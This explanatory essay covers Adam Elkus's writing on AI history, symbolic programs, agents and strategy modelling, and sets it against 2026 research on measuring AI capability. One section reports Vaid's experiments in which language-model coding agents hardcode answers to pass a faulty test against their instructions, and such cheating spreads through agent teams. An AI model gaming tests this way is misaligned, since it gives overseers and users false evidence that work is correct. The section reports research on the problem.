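# Adam Elkus on the history of AI, symbolic programs and machine agents

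## Who Adam Elkus is and which parts of AI history they draw on

Adam Elkus is a writer on strategy and technology whose essays of the mid-2010s use the history of artificial intelligence (AI) to criticise how defence analysts, technologists and AI researchers talk about machines. At the time, Elkus was a doctoral student in computational social science, the study of societies with computer models, at George Mason University and a columnist at War on the Rocks, an online magazine on national security. Elkus argued that military debate should consider software agents in general, not only robots, that strategists could test their theories by writing them as programs, and that the "human values" in a machine always belong to some particular group of people.

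Elkus came to computing from the humanities. According to *Adam Elkus*, a profile by the Washington think tank New America, they hold a bachelor's degree in diplomacy and world affairs from Occidental College and a master's in security studies from Georgetown. New America made them a fellow of its Cybersecurity Initiative. In *Towards Computational Strategy (Part I)*, a blog post from their first semester at George Mason, Elkus writes that a friend persuaded them to leave international relations for the new programme, and that they briefly gave up on strategy before making it the centre of their studies. Their first programs included a model of military mobilisation that they called "very, very crude". They planned to learn Lisp, the classic programming language of AI, over the winter and take a survey course in AI in the spring. They expected to borrow from computer science as political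 scientists borrow from statistics, without ever matching a specialist.

The first of the main texts, Elkus's *Artificial Intelligence: War's New Grammar*, appeared in War on the Rocks in March 2014. Later that year Elkus wrote in Slate against "AI fear mongering". In a passage that the blog Subrealism reposted as *don't fear artificial intelligence* (2014), they warn that such talk deepens the public's helplessness before complex technology. Two heavily footnoted articles followed in 2015: *Strategic Theory and the Logic of Computational Modeling*, in the autumn issue of Infinity Journal (now Military Strategy Magazine), and *The Importance of History in Technology and Security Policy Analysis*, in Small Wars Journal on 1 December. *Man, the Machine, and War*, a War on the Rocks column from the same year, covers the Pentagon's plan to team soldiers with machine intelligence. Slate published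 *How to Be Good*, on machine values, on 20 April 2016, and the newsletter writer Sonya Mann quoted another long essay by Elkus on the same theme. Ribbonfarm's *About Adam Elkus* collects two more essays, on strategy and on manipulation. No essay on AI by Elkus from 2017 or later has turned up, so their view of the language models of the 2020s is unknown.

### Symbolic AI and expert systems

The name "artificial intelligence" dates from a 1955 proposal for a summer workshop at Dartmouth College. Its organisers conjectured that people could in principle describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. Two of the participants, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, made the idea more specific by proposing that human minds and digital computers both take in symbols and manipulate them by formal rules. Research based on this idea became known as symbolic AI. In 1985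 the philosopher John Haugeland nicknamed it "Good Old-Fashioned AI", or GOFAI.

A small example shows the method. Suppose a programmer wants a ship's computer to sort approaching aircraft, and writes two rules:

- If an aircraft has no flight plan and does not answer the radio, then it is unidentified.
- If an aircraft is unidentified and is flying towards the ship, then alert the captain.

An operator enters that an aircraft has no flight plan, has not answered the radio and is heading towards the ship. The first rule matches these facts and adds a new one, "unidentified". The second rule then matches, and the alarm sounds. Anyone can retrace the two steps and see why the alarm sounded. But a lost pilot with a broken radio sets off the same alarm, because the programmer wrote no rule about broken radios.

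Expert systems apply this method to a specialist's trade. Edward Feigenbaum, the Stanford computer scientist who named the field, proposed that experts' power comes mainly from what they know and only secondarily from how they reason. "Knowledge engineers" therefore interviewed specialists and wrote down their answers as rules. MYCIN, which Stanford researchers built in the 1970s to identify bacterial infections and recommend antibiotics, had several hundred rules. One was roughly this: if the organism is gram-negative, rod-shaped and anaerobic, there is evidence of strength 0.6 that it is *Bacteroides*. MYCIN worked backwards from possible conclusions, prompting the doctor for the facts that a relevant rule required. When two rules supported the same conclusion with strengths *a* and *b*, it combined them as *a* + *b*(1 − *a*), so 0.6 and 0.7 gave 0.88.

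Each such rule took the time of a specialist and an engineer. A new rule could conflict with existing ones, and when medical practice changed, someone had to go back through the collection by hand. The systems were also brittle, an engineering term for programs that work on the cases their builders foresaw and fail abruptly on others. A doctor who entered results from a contaminated sample could still get a confident recommendation unless someone had written a rule about contamination.

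### The AI winters

An AI winter is a period in which funding for AI and interest in it decline after its promises fail. Wikipedia's article *AI winter* traces the term to a public debate at a 1984 meeting of American AI researchers. It describes a chain reaction in which pessimism spreads from researchers to the press and then to funders, and serious research stops.

Histories commonly place the first AI winter between about 1974 and 1980. In 1967, Marvin Minsky of MIT had predicted that the problem of creating AI would be "substantially solved" within a generation. Government funding began to decline soon afterwards, which IEEE Spectrum's *The Turbulent Past and Uncertain Future of Artificial Intelligence* attributes to a sense that the research was not living up to its hype. In Britain, a sceptical 1973 report by the mathematician James Lighthill hastened the cuts.

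Expert systems revived AI funding in the early 1980s, and their failure brought on the second AI winter, usually dated from about 1987 to 1993. *The Perils of Overhyping Artificial Intelligence*, by Horowitz and Kahn, describes the American military's part in it. In 1983 the Pentagon's research arm, DARPA, began the Strategic Computing Initiative, a ten-year, $1 billion programme in machine intelligence. Computer scientists criticised it as unrealistic from the start, and when it disappointed the Pentagon, funders shied away from AI for years. Japan's rival scheme, the Fifth Generation project, quietly dropped its original goals in the 1990s. The market for specialised Lisp computers collapsed in 1987 as cheaper general-purpose machines caught up, and the Strategic Computing Initiative cancelled new spending on AI a year later.

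Not every historian accepts that there were two AI winters. *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, a history column in the computing magazine Communications of the ACM, argues that there was no winter in the 1970s because the community of AI researchers grew steadily through the decade. It says the only real winter began in the late 1980s and lasted two decades. Both accounts may be right about what they measure, because government grants can shrink while a research community grows.

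When the field recovered, researchers turned to probability, which had played no part in the dominant approaches of the 1960s to 1980s, according to a later column in Communications of the ACM. Neural networks, which learn from examples instead of following hand-written rules, also revived. Elkus was writing in the middle of this revival, and notes in the 2014 essay that Google has just put a substantial sum into "deep learning", the new form of neural network. Symbolic methods survive in hybrids. Scientific American gives the example of AlphaGeometry, a Google DeepMind system for mathematics olympiad problems that combines a neural network with symbolic reasoning.

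### Agents and bounded rationality

The standard university textbook of AI, by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, came out in 1995, and its authors organised the field around the idea of an agent. An agent is anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through actuators. A designer supplies a performance measure, which is a score for the results of the agent's behaviour. A *rational* agent then picks the action with the highest expected score, given everything it has perceived so far and whatever knowledge the designer built in:

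best action = the *a* that maximises E[score | percepts so far, built-in knowledge, *a*]

An agent's best plan depends heavily on how its designer scores it. If a designer scores a robot vacuum cleaner by the amount of dirt it collects, its best plan is to clean the floor, tip the dirt out and collect it again. Tipping the dirt out wouldn't raise its score if the designer scored it by how clean the floor was.

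In the 2014 essay, Elkus repeats the definition in shortened form, describing an agent as a program that senses and responds to its environment and makes the best decision given a performance measure and a belief about the alternatives. This version does not distinguish agents from rational agents, and it leaves out people, whom the textbook also counts as agents. These differences matter little for Elkus's purpose, which is to place robots within a much larger family of programs. Two years later, in *How to Be Good*, Elkus accused Russell and others of ignoring the lessons of an earlier debate about machines and values. *Too smart for our own good*, a response on the website of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI, found it amusing that Russell, the textbook's co-author, should need a history lesson.

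The formula requires more calculation than any real agent can do. Herbert Simon, who won the Nobel prize in economics in 1978, based much of his work on this point. He used the term "bounded rationality" to describe how people have limited time, knowledge and computing power, and so make choices using heuristics, or rules of thumb.

Chess illustrates this limit. In principle, a perfect player could trace every line of play to its end and score it 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. The player would then work backwards, assuming that they always choose the move with the highest value and that their opponent always chooses the lowest. This procedure is called minimax. But a typical position offers about 30 legal moves, so looking four moves ahead, two by each side, means examining some 810,000 lines of play, and looking ten ahead means about 590 trillion. Claude Shannon, another of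 the Dartmouth organisers, put the number of possible games at around 10^120. A human player therefore looks first at checks, captures and threats, ignores most other moves, and settles on one that seems good enough. Simon called this last step "satisficing".

Elkus tells the chess story in the Small Wars Journal article using another of Simon's terms, "procedural rationality", which concerns how an agent decides. Expert players have stored up heuristics, so they need to consider only the most useful moves. Elkus then turns to the game of go, where the successful programs of the time used a different procedure, Monte Carlo tree search. Such a program plays out many sample games from the current position and has to divide them between moves that have done well so far and moves it has hardly tried. Elkus compares this to a climber who can follow a path known to lead up the mountain or try a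 new one that might lead higher. Research on the two games thus produced two pictures of rational choice. Elkus concludes from this that officials should ask what a system's designers assumed about its environment before trusting its answers.

Computer chess fits Simon's picture less well than the article implies. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined around 200 million positions a second, and John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, complained that it had won by brute force instead of recreating human thought. A program can evidently beat experts without being a good theory of how they think. Elkus mentions Deep Blue only to note that it could not have played poker or backgammon. The go example was also soon out of date, because DeepMind's AlphaGo, which combined tree search with neural networks, defeated the champion Lee Sedol three months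 after the article appeared.

### What Elkus takes from this history

Elkus knows the Cold War period best. In the Small Wars Journal article they describe how slow computers and the strain of air defence work led scientists to ask how much information a person or a machine can process under stress. Researchers could not study a nuclear crisis directly, so they turned to games. Elkus follows the historian Lawrence Freedman in denying that these researchers shared a single idea of rationality. The strategist Thomas Schelling, for instance, drew on history, psychology and mathematical thought experiments, while others ran laboratory studies. Elkus also likes to point out the older military origins of new technology. The Metropolis-Hastings algorithm, a statistical method that data scientists use every day, came out of work on the atomic bomb. In *Man, the Machine, and War*, Elkus traces the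 Pentagon's human-machine "centaurs" back to J.C.R. Licklider, a computing pioneer who called for "man-computer symbiosis" in 1960 and gave battle planning as one of its uses.

Elkus writes little about the AI winters, and none of the four defence essays contains the phrase. The Small Wars Journal article has two sentences on a "failed project", which a footnote identifies as Strategic Computing. It says the project owed its funding partly to fear of Japanese competition, but does not explain why it failed. The centaur column adds that some people at the time feared DARPA's plans for automated missile defence would end in an unintended catastrophe, and it calls present-day systems "narrow and often brittle". Elkus does not discuss MYCIN or the expert-systems boom, although the Infinity Journal article cites a 1992 book by Norvig that rebuilds a MYCIN-style system in Lisp.

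Some of Elkus's history is approximate. People wrote the programs, including the winner, that competed in a famous 1980s tournament in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game about cooperation and betrayal. But in *Master and (Drone) Commander*, a blog post on the computer game StarCraft, Elkus writes that the political scientist Robert Axelrod found the winner with a genetic algorithm, which breeds better programs from the most successful ones. Axelrod turned to genetic algorithms in a later study. The 2014 essay also treats symbolic methods as the epitome of "Strong AI", the attempt to reproduce human-like thought, as opposed to "Weak AI", which only gets tasks done. MYCIN does not fit this division, because its builders used symbols and rules to get a task done.

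Elkus's view of symbolic AI depends on the task. In 2014 they pointed out that people can build a spam filter without knowing how a brain recognises spam, and that most AI researchers had stopped caring whether their programs resembled minds. A year later, in Infinity Journal, they recommended Lisp and similar languages to students of strategy, who do need to model a mind, including a commander's plans, memories and mistaken beliefs.

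## Why Elkus prefers to talk about agents rather than "intelligence"

Elkus set out the case for agents in *Artificial Intelligence: War's New Grammar*. The title adapts a remark by Carl von Clausewitz, the Prussian theorist of war, that war has its own grammar but takes its logic from politics. In 2014 defence analysts were arguing mostly about robots, and especially about whether a machine may lawfully or morally decide to kill. Elkus thought the debate drew too much on films and television and too little on the AI people were already using.

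### Tasks, minds and robots

Most AI researchers do not try to copy the mind. To explain why, Elkus quotes the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, who considered the question of whether machines can think "about as relevant as the question of whether Submarines Can Swim". Navy officials do not worry that a submarine moves differently from a fish. Building a machine with a human-like mind would require solving some of the deepest problems in philosophy and cognitive science, and perhaps simulating a whole brain. Elkus reports that academics often avoided such work, partly because progress was so hard and partly because the field attracted "quacks".

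Elkus points out that an agent, as textbooks define it, does not need a body. A program needs one only if its goal involves acting on physical things, and most goals do not. Apple's Siri, for example, can find a burger restaurant without existing outside the phone. Elkus also cites Anthony Cruz, an army officer who imagined a "robot general" that would sift raw intelligence, monitor surveillance feeds, make recommendations to the commander and control swarms of drones too large for one person to manage. An analyst who thinks only about robots would miss most of this work.

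Elkus draws more from Dijkstra's comparison than it supports. Engineers can ask how many different tasks one program can do while ignoring the word "think," just as a navy can measure how fast and how deep a submarine goes while ignoring the word "swim." Elkus conflates whether a program thinks with how many tasks it can do because of how they use the terms Strong AI and Weak AI.

### Strong and weak AI

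The terms "weak AI" and "strong AI" come from the philosopher John Searle, who meant something else by them. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), Searle defined weak AI as the view that computers are a powerful tool for studying the mind, because they let psychologists state and test hypotheses precisely. Strong AI was the view that a computer with the right program literally has a mind and understands things.

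Searle accepted weak AI and attacked strong AI with a thought experiment. A person who knows no Chinese sits in a room and answers written questions in Chinese by following a rulebook for matching characters. Searle argued that the answers could be perfect and the person would still understand no Chinese, so following a program cannot be enough for understanding.

Searle classified claims about programs, whereas Elkus classifies research by its aim. Elkus pairs Strong AI with symbolic methods, but the pairing doesn't fit MYCIN, because the aim of research doesn't determine its method. A programmer can filter spam with hand-written rules or a neural network, and a psychologist can use either to model memory. By Searle's definition, the programs Elkus later recommended to students of strategy are weak AI, even though they are meant to represent a commander's mind.

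The confusion mainly affects Elkus's picture of the field. Elkus assumed that a machine with broad human abilities would have to copy human thought, so general AI looked like a marginal pursuit. The point about robots is largely unaffected, because it needs only the definition of an agent.

That picture no longer holds, because general-purpose models are now the main product of the leading laboratories. Anthropic did not have to emulate a brain to build the single underlying model described in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). According to that document, the model helped engineers move large software systems, designed three working electronic devices, solved two open problems in the physics of black holes and formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours.

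### Advice that people cannot follow

Elkus focuses on the person who acts on a machine's advice rather than on a robot that decides to kill. A commander might attack a target because a program recommended it, without being able to follow the program's reasoning. The commander still pulls the trigger, but Elkus asks whether the person or the machine is then the "autonomous" one.

A year later Elkus took up the Pentagon's answer to this problem in his War on the Rocks column *Man, the Machine, and War*. Robert Work, the deputy secretary of defense, wanted to counter Russian and Chinese military advances by teaming people with machines. His model was "centaur" chess, in which a computer searches the moves and a human partner judges the results. Elkus ruled out full automation, citing research on the "irony of automation," in which replacing people to make work easier often creates new problems.

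Teams have their own difficulties. Soldiers have to learn how the machine "thinks", and engineers have to put existing military doctrine into a form the machine can process. Elkus also doubted that the advantage would last, because commercial companies were developing much of the same technology and rivals could respond in kind.

In his Slate essay against Elon Musk, Elkus applies the worry about understanding to the general public. Musk told an MIT symposium in October 2014 that AI was "our biggest existential threat" and compared it to "summoning the demon", according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Will the machines take over*. In the passage that Subrealism reposted, Elkus likens Musk to the village elder in an old horror film who sends the villagers out with pitchforks. Elkus thinks an autonomous person understands everyday technology at least roughly and can make confident decisions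 about it. Talk of demons widens the gap between the people who build self-driving cars and the people who will ride in them. Elkus does agree with Musk that programmers alone should not decide the future of AI.

This argument is about the effects of Musk's words, but the passage gives no evidence that they made anyone more helpless. Even if they did, AI could still be as dangerous as Musk said. Musk was also calling for governments to regulate AI, which is one way for people who cannot program to influence it.

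### Manipulated inputs and groups of agents

An opponent can exploit an agent without breaking into it. Elkus mentions mathematicians who worked out the matching rules of dating sites and used them to find better partners. Fiona Higgins, a security researcher, argued that if a robot learns from its surroundings, a military adversary could influence it by controlling what it senses. Suppose a supply drone learns from experience which roads are safe. An enemy who stops attacking one road for a month could teach the drone to use it, then ambush it there.

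Elkus's last danger is that programs can each work as designed but perform badly together. A defence system might contain subprograms from different agencies, each raising its own score at the expense of the whole system. Elkus gives no worked example, but an invented one shows how this can happen. Two subprograms, A and B, send reports over the same radio channel. Each can transmit at a low rate or at full rate, and its designer scores it by how many of its own reports get through.

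| | B at low rate | B at full rate |
|---|---|---|
| **A at low rate** | A 4, B 4 (total 8) | A 1, B 6 (total 7) |
| **A at full rate** | A 6, B 1 (total 7) | A 2, B 2 (total 4) |

If B transmits at the low rate, A scores 4 at the low rate and 6 at full rate. If B transmits at full rate, A scores 1 at the low rate and 2 at full rate. Full rate is better for A in both cases, and the same reasoning applies to B. Both therefore choose full rate and jam the channel, and their combined score is 4 instead of the 8 they would get if both used the low rate. An engineer testing either program alone would not find a fault.

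The obvious fix is to score both programs by the total. The low rate is then always the better choice, because the total is 8 instead of 7 if the other program is at the low rate, and 7 instead of 4 if the other is at full rate. But programs that learn by trial and error start without this table and get only the total after each round.

Suppose A is at full rate and B at the low rate, for a total of 7. In the next round, A drops to the low rate as B tries full rate, and the total is 7 again. A's change would have raised the total to 8 if B had stayed at the low rate, but the score doesn't show this.

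The credit assignment problem is the problem of working out how much each part contributed to a shared result. Marvin Minsky described a version of it in 1961 for programs that play games such as chess, which learn whether they have won only after many moves and must divide the credit among those moves. In a group, a designer must also divide the credit among the agents. One method compares the actual total with an estimate of what the total would have been if A had acted differently and B had acted the same. In the second round above, the total was 7 with A at the low rate and would have been 4 with A at full rate, so A gets a credit of 3. Such estimates are easy with two programs and a complete table, but become very hard with hundreds of programs that keep changing in response to one another.

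Elkus names the credit assignment problem without explaining it, and complains that "one searches in vain" for it in discussions of future war. Elkus cites the roboticist Lynne Parker, who noted that learning methods suited to a single robot fail with groups. Engineers can simplify the problem by making all the robots alike, but coordination remains complex, and military teams are likely to mix designs.

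### Does "intelligence" name one measurable thing?

In the 2017 Ribbonfarm essay *The Strategy of No Strategy*, Elkus wrote that people "think too much about superintelligent adversaries" and come to model themselves on them. Elkus was discussing how people think about strategy, not forecasting AI. Elkus wanted strategists to study real players, such as a college roommate who stayed up all night on computer games for no reward, before theorising about flawless planners.

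Whether "intelligence" is a useful word for machines depends partly on whether anyone can measure it. The Epoch Capabilities Index, run by the research group Epoch AI, is a serious attempt. Its method comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, who gave each AI model a single number for its capability. Each benchmark, or standard test, has a number for its difficulty and another, the slope, for how quickly scores rise as models improve. Leaving aside lucky guesses, an S-shaped curve connects them:

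expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty should score 50%. With a slope of 1, a model two units more capable should score about 88%, and one two units less capable about 12%. Ho and colleagues fitted the capabilities, difficulties and slopes to results from around 40 benchmarks and 200 models, so they could compare models that had never been run on the same test. The rankings matched the researchers' experience of using the models.

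One number can summarise many tests, which suggests that the tests have something in common. But the procedure gives every model one number whether or not its abilities rise together, and Ho and colleagues call the assumption that they do "over-simplified". They warn that developers can tune a model to do well on particular benchmarks without improving it in general.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), prefers a different number, perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model that gives each correct next word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, and lower is better. Pachocki argues that the many techniques of modern AI mostly harness an intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a model to predict a very large body of text. This is nearly the opposite of Elkus's picture of separate programs for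 separate jobs. Pachocki proposed that AI companies use perplexity, along with other measurements, to set common limits on how far they advance before they can understand and monitor their models.

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied that the measure is an excellent research tool but has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. The Chinese news site ifeng set them out in 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026):

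- It misses what a model gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 predicts text better than its o3 but scores 137 on Anthropic's own capability scale, against 149 for o3. A limit would have stopped the less capable model first.
- Developers could change their training so that the measure gets worse and the model does not.
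- Companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of producing models that act against human intentions.

Kaplan was using one single-number measure to criticise another, not objecting to the Epoch index. Anthropic's capability scale is adapted from that index, according to the online notes *Epoch AI*, but its scores are not comparable with the public ones because it includes added tests.

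Other evidence confirms that models with the same perplexity can differ in capability. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov compared models that anyone can download. Among those with equal perplexity, scores on the Epoch index still rose about half as fast as they did among the best downloadable models overall. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, adds that perplexity also depends on which text a developer uses and how it splits that text into units, which makes comparing companies difficult.

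A high score also does not guarantee that a model can do a particular job. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met Epoch's standard for employees, including the two at the top of its index. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, reports that the writer Ethan Mollick calls Fable 5.2 "jagged AGI", a general intelligence with uneven abilities.

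"Intelligence" can therefore be measured well enough to rank models and follow their progress, which is better than Elkus's 2014 essay suggests. But it is a poor guide for a commander deciding whether to trust a program with a given task. Elkus's questions about what the program senses and how its designer scores it are more useful for that decision. Kaplan similarly proposes that companies also track how well models evade monitoring and how much they speed up AI research.

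### Are groups of agents the neglected risk?

Elkus's warning about groups has held up better than their account of general AI. The most detailed evidence comes from *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), which reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six commercial language models. Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the tests contained a wrong answer. For example, if a program must add two numbers and a test expects 2 + 2 to equal 5, a correct program fails, but an agent can cheat by adding a line that returns 5 for those inputs. The instructions forbade this and required agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task.

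When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of each member's previous submission. An automatic check labelled code "accepted" if it passed the visible tests. Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Rejecting the cheats gave limited protection. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them still cheated.

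Cheating also spread through larger groups. Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents and planted one agent in each network that cheated in every round. Each agent saw the code of six neighbours, and no agent's work carried a label. On the first problem, the share of agents who cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. When honest agents posted warnings, the share reached only 12%. In a separate experiment with teams, 82% of agents still cheated after a warning if the automatic check had accepted the cheat, compared with 20% if the cheat had no label.

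These results support Elkus's claim that people cannot predict how a group will behave from how its members behave alone. But the mechanism is different. In the radio example, each program gains at the other's expense, whereas Vaid's agents had nothing to gain from a teammate's failure and followed one another's example. Some agents also cheated without a teammate's example. When Vaid told single agents that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 when they had neither that sentence nor any teammates' work to read. A planted cheat in a shared record resembles the manipulated inputs that worried Higgins at least as much as it resembles a conflict between subprograms.

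It is still unclear how often agents cheat this way in ordinary use. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with a faulty test. The habit also did not always last. On a second problem, all 3,055 agents in the networks followed the rule. Groups also get more attention than they did in 2014, and Vaid cites several other 2026 studies on conformity, collusion and cheating among agents.

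How an agent behaves depends heavily on its model. About four-fifths of Vaid's agents ran on one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it could see an accepted cheat. Mawer (2026), in *Do AI Coding Agents Cheat on Tests?*, planted an approved cheat in a software project and ran Anthropic's coding agent on it 200 times. None of the runs copied or removed the cheat. Mawer contrasts this with Vaid's 94%, but it fits Vaid's own result for Claude. Other tests may rank the models differently, since Vaid also cites a study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Elkus's definition of an agent leaves out training, which can make two agents with the same instructions, inputs and performance measure behave in opposite ways.

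## Symbolic programs as a way to state and test theories of strategy

A program can represent a commander as well as advise one. Elkus developed this idea in a 2015 Infinity Journal article for strategists who were suspicious of models, and called their suspicion "understandable". Strategic theory studies how people tie force and other means to political ends against an opponent who reacts. Elkus proposed writing some of this field's theories as computational models, programs that state a theory precisely enough for a researcher to run and examine it. The article sketches two designs but includes no finished program.

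### What words, statistics and game theory leave out

Most strategic theory consists of prose and historical cases. Elkus values both, but warns that ambiguity in ordinary language can hide assumptions or contradictions. Cases can also mislead, because a historian who knows how a war ended can read a coherent strategy into events that had none.

Elkus does not work through an example, so here is an invented one. A defence plan reads: "Hold six companies in reserve and send three to each threatened town." As a line of a program, the rule is:

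companies needed = 3 × number of threatened towns

One threatened town needs three companies and two need six. Three would need nine, but there are only six, so the program stops. The plan therefore works only if the enemy never threatens more than two towns at once, an assumption nobody had written down. The planner can now state it as a claim about the enemy and look for evidence, or change the rule. Changing the rule to send two companies to each town would assume that two are enough, and defending only the two most important towns would require a ranking.

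Anyone could find this mistake on paper, but a real plan may have hundreds of rules that affect one another. Programming can also introduce hidden assumptions. For example, if the programmer lists the towns alphabetically and the program fills requests in that order, the last town gets no troops because of its name.

Elkus explains why the mathematical methods of social science had not already solved the problem. Statistical studies usually treat strategies as simple alternatives, such as airpower or landpower, and estimate which works better. But the effects of airpower and landpower do not simply add up, and data on wars are scarce. Game theory works out what follows from assumptions about the players. Elkus mainly objects that it too represents strategy as a discrete choice. By strategy, strategists usually mean something broader, such as a bridge between goals and behaviour or a way of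 changing the situation to one's own advantage.

The complaint fits simple games better than game theory as a whole, where a strategy can be a complete plan with a move for every situation. Even so, whoever sets up the game fixes the available moves in advance, and the solution does not show how people would arrive at it. Epstein (2023), in *Inverse Generative Social Science*, recalls an experiment at the RAND Corporation in which two mathematicians played the Prisoner's Dilemma 100 times. Both knew when the game would end. In the last round, each does better by betraying the other because there are no later rounds to consider. Cooperating in round 99 therefore cannot encourage cooperation in round 100, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Yet one mathematician cooperated in 68% of the rounds and the other in 78%.

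### Two ways to write a theory as a program

Elkus recommends object-oriented languages such as Python and Java for theories about organisations. An object combines data with the procedures that use them. A class is a template for objects, and a subclass inherits the template and adds to it. In a model of a navy, "officer" might be a class with a rank and a promotion record, and "aviator" might be a subclass that also favours aircraft carriers. Researchers use such objects to build agent-based models, in which many simulated actors follow rules and interact.

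Elkus's example is Stephen Peter Rosen's theory of military innovation, which describes a struggle between factions of a military organisation over its future. In a program, each faction would be an object with ranks, promotion details and the ability to push its own agenda. The programmer would then place the organisation among simulated foreign rivals that respond to the same changes in technology and strategy. To run the model, the programmer would have to decide how many senior posts a faction needs before it can change doctrine, which a prose account can leave open. Running the model without the rivals would show whether the internal struggle is enough to produce innovation in it.

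Elkus recommends symbolic languages such as Lisp for expressing theories about what goes on in a commander's mind. A Lisp programmer can build a program in layers, each using the concepts defined in the layer below. In a model of campaign planning, the lower layers might define units and roads, and the higher layers might define supply lines, goals and plans. Rules would then turn the planners' knowledge and goals into orders.

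Symbolic programs could also model how leaders use historical analogies. Elkus cites Yuen Foong Khong's *Analogies at War*, a book about how comparisons with Korea, Munich and Dien Bien Phu influenced American decisions on Vietnam in 1965. A program could store each past crisis as a list of features and retrieve the one that best matches the present. The programmer would have to specify which features count and how much, and could then test whether a small change in the weights makes the program retrieve Dien Bien Phu instead of Munich.

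Symbolic AI thus has a use again as a language for stating theories, and the brittleness that was a danger in MYCIN becomes helpful. When a model of a campaign plan produces absurd orders, the researcher can trace them back through the rules and may find a flaw in the planners' reasoning. The programmer may instead have introduced the flaw, so someone has to check the program against what the planners believed.

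Elkus ties each design to a family of languages more tightly than necessary. Python programmers can write if-then rules, and Lisp has had objects since the 1980s. The choice of design should depend on whether the theory is about actors who affect one another or about the contents of one actor's mind.

### Testing a model that does not forecast

Elkus rejects prediction as the only test of a model. Prediction works best when the subject is regular and stable, which war is not. A model can also help researchers expose assumptions, decide what data to collect or narrow the range of plausible outcomes. Elkus suggests judging a computational theory by how many of the important behaviours it reproduces, how many situations it covers and how few mechanisms it needs.

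These standards are enough to find contradictions. For example, the plan with six companies fails against three threatened towns whatever the real enemy does. The standards are too weak to establish whether a theory is true, because a program can produce the right behaviour for the wrong reason. Epstein, whose article *Why Model?* Elkus cites in defence of models that do not predict, accepts this. In Epstein's view, researchers who cannot "grow" a social pattern from the behaviour of plausible individuals have not explained it. But growing the pattern only makes the model a candidate explanation, since many different sets of rules may produce the same result. Researchers then need new data about individuals to choose between them.

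Suppose two models of Rosen's navy produce equally rapid innovation, one because young aviators are promoted and the other because admirals fear a foreign rival. Personnel records could help decide between them by showing whether the promotions came before the change in doctrine. The researcher would be predicting what unexamined records contain rather than forecasting a war. Elkus's approach therefore needs evidence that the modeller did not use to build the model, even though it does not need forecasts.

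In *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*, Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026) tested readable programs in this way. They used records of 129,087 choices that 411 people made in repeated games of rock-paper-scissors against 15 bots. Four language models then played the same bots, making 90,000 choices each. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites programs to improve their scores, searched for Python programs that predicted each player's next move. The researchers tested the programs on games they had not used for fitting, and picked the simplest one that predicted almost as well as the best.

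The program for people counts how often the opponent has played each move, while the one for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro counts which move tends to follow which. Against a bot that cycles through rock, paper and scissors, the first count shows only that the moves are equally common, but the second reveals the cycle. Both programs also track which replies have worked, so the program for people can still find a way to beat the bot by trial and error. The difference in what they count may explain why the Gemini models and OpenAI's GPT 5.1 won more often than people did. Wang and colleagues treat the programs as hypotheses, because a program can predict a player's choices without working as the player does.

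These are readable theories of the kind Elkus wanted, but the researchers chose them largely by how well they predicted play. Rock-paper-scissors is also a game in which strategy really is a series of discrete choices. Nobody has a record of wartime commanders' decisions comparable to the 129,087 decisions in the rock-paper-scissors data.

### The case against formalising

Elkus became more sceptical in *The Strategy of No Strategy*, a 2017 Ribbonfarm essay that called the urge to formalise "a trap" because people who build models imagine that they stand outside them. Traders, for example, use financial models to make the decisions those models describe.

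The essay also criticises Herbert Simon, whom Elkus counts among their intellectual heroes. Simon held that ill-structured problems are well-structured problems that nobody has structured yet. Elkus replies that some problems have no best structure, and a person has to switch between several ways of representing them. The program for the six companies cannot switch in this way, so it can show that three towns are too many to defend, but not that the planner should have been defending the bridges.

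Elkus argues that a plan guides action only weakly and that people mostly use it afterwards to explain what they did. In StarCraft, where two players build bases and direct armies in real time, experts perform hundreds of actions a minute, and a plan stays valid for only a few minutes.

Elkus's example of winning without a plan is again Monte Carlo tree search, this time as the writer David Auerbach described it. To choose a move in go, a program repeats four steps thousands of times:

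1. It follows the moves that currently score best until it reaches a position it has not recorded.
2. It adds that position to its record.
3. It plays the game out from there with random or roughly chosen moves.
4. It credits the win or loss to every move on the path.

A common formula for the score in the first step is:

score = wins / tries + c × √(ln(total tries) / tries)

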